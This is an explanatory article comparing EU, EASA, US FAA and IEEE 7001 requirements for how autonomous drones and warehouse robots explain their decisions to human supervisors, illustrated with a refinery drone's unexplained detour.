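The change spares manufacturers some duplicated work. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a summary from a French workplace-risk body, says they should not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* opposes the change because AI increasingly performs safety-critical functions in machines, and workers can be hurt or killed when it fails. It calls for failures to remain traceable and human oversight to remain possible.

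The objection is about what the Commission will write. The move itself adds no delay, because the amendment postponed the AI Act's own requirements for products to the same date. The law also requires the Commission to keep protection consistent with the AI Act, but until the new requirements exist, nobody can check whether they preserve Article 14's list of what a supervisor must be able to do. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, which could be a year and a half, robots will be subject only to the existing clauses on plans, alerts and records.

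### European aviation rules

The EU's obligation is looser for drones. The Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes new aviation rules about AI safety components. The July amendment extended this obligation to more parts of aviation law but set no deadline for new rules.

Existing drone law mostly requires warnings. Many drones with a class label have to warn the remote pilot when the battery is low, and those with a system for detecting restricted airspace have to alert the pilot to a possible breach. An operator could not learn from either warning why a drone had left its route. Flights beyond visual line of sight usually need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and the authority could ask as part of that assessment how the operator would recognise that a detour was a mistake.

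EASA has gone further in non-binding guidance. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those for people using a system in operation. For these users, EASA expects an applicant to identify which outputs need explaining and to ensure that the explanations are valid. Explanations should be clear and let users judge whether a decision was appropriate. The level of detail should suit the task and the user's expertise, the timing should suit the urgency of the situation, and more detail should be available on request.

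At the refinery, the message "Crane detected" is clear and prompt, but it wouldn't help the operator judge the detour. "Boom reported by front camera, not confirmed by laser scanner", shown beside the camera frame, would help much more.

In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first proposal to turn this guidance into detailed specifications. It planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. Both the concept paper and the first proposal concentrate on AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leave more autonomous systems for later. Those systems may include a drone that changes its own route while a person watches, even though its operator particularly needs to know why it did so.

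### Supervising flights in the United States

US companies currently fly small drones beyond visual line of sight mainly under waivers from the FAA's Part 107 rules. A certified remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and must be able to direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules. This implies that the pilot needs enough information to stay in control, but Part 107 doesn't require the drone to explain its decisions. The pilot must report an accident within ten days if it causes serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone.

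Under the proposed Part 108 rules, an operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety of a company's flights, while flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft. The company would have to ensure that both were suitably trained. The proposal covers what coordinators must be able to do in much more detail than what they must understand. It contains no general duty to tell them why an aircraft changed course, though the final rule could differ.

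Without such a duty, a flight coordinator at the refinery might see the detour and have a "return to base" button, but get no explanation to help them decide whether to press it. Training could partly make up for this by teaching coordinators which causes to check first.

### The levels of IEEE 7001

The engineering association IEEE publishes a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021. It sets levels from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, and does so separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A drone might therefore reach level 4 for investigators but only level 1 for users. These are the levels for users:

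| Level | What users get | At the refinery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written information about how the system works, with example situations | A page in the manual about detours |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A practice flight with a simulated crane |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | An answer to "Why did you turn?" |
| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | An answer to "What if the gusts get stronger?" |
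| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs | A running account that gets shorter when the operator is busy |

IEEE 7001 defines transparency as passing on honest information relevant to the causes of an action, in a form the recipient can understand. This definition excludes a language model's plausible guess, whereas the Machinery Regulation's clause does not clearly exclude one.

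A higher level isn't always safer. Levels 3 and 4 help only an operator who knows to ask, while level 5 could overload someone who is watching several drones. The levels describe what kind of explanation is available, so a company still has to test whether it helps operators make better decisions.

### The drone and the robot compared

Suppose the refinery drone turns onto its detour and, on the same day, the warehouse robot takes the longer aisle.

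| Rules | Refinery drone | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Most likely nothing about the detour | A reason, if the robot is self-evolving; a warning if a supervisor must intervene; a log of safety decisions |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Nothing directly | Nothing directly; matching machinery requirements by August 2028 |
| European aviation rules | Warnings about matters such as a low battery; a reason only under EASA's non-binding guidance | Not applicable |
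| US drone rules | No reason, under either the current or the proposed rules | Not applicable |
| IEEE 7001, if a company adopts it | A reason on request from level 3 | A reason on request from level 3 |

EU law is more likely to require an explanation for a robot's decisions than for a drone's, although the drone's operator has less time and more to lose from a wrong override. The difference comes from how the EU assigns machines to different laws and has little to do with what the operators need.

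A refinery can set its own requirements in the purchase contract without waiting for the law to change. It could require the drone to show the recorded cause and the camera frame within one second of any unplanned turn, and to store for a year the inputs that led to each detour. Before accepting the drone, the refinery could stage 50 detours with known causes, including steam, and check how often the drone's message named the right cause.
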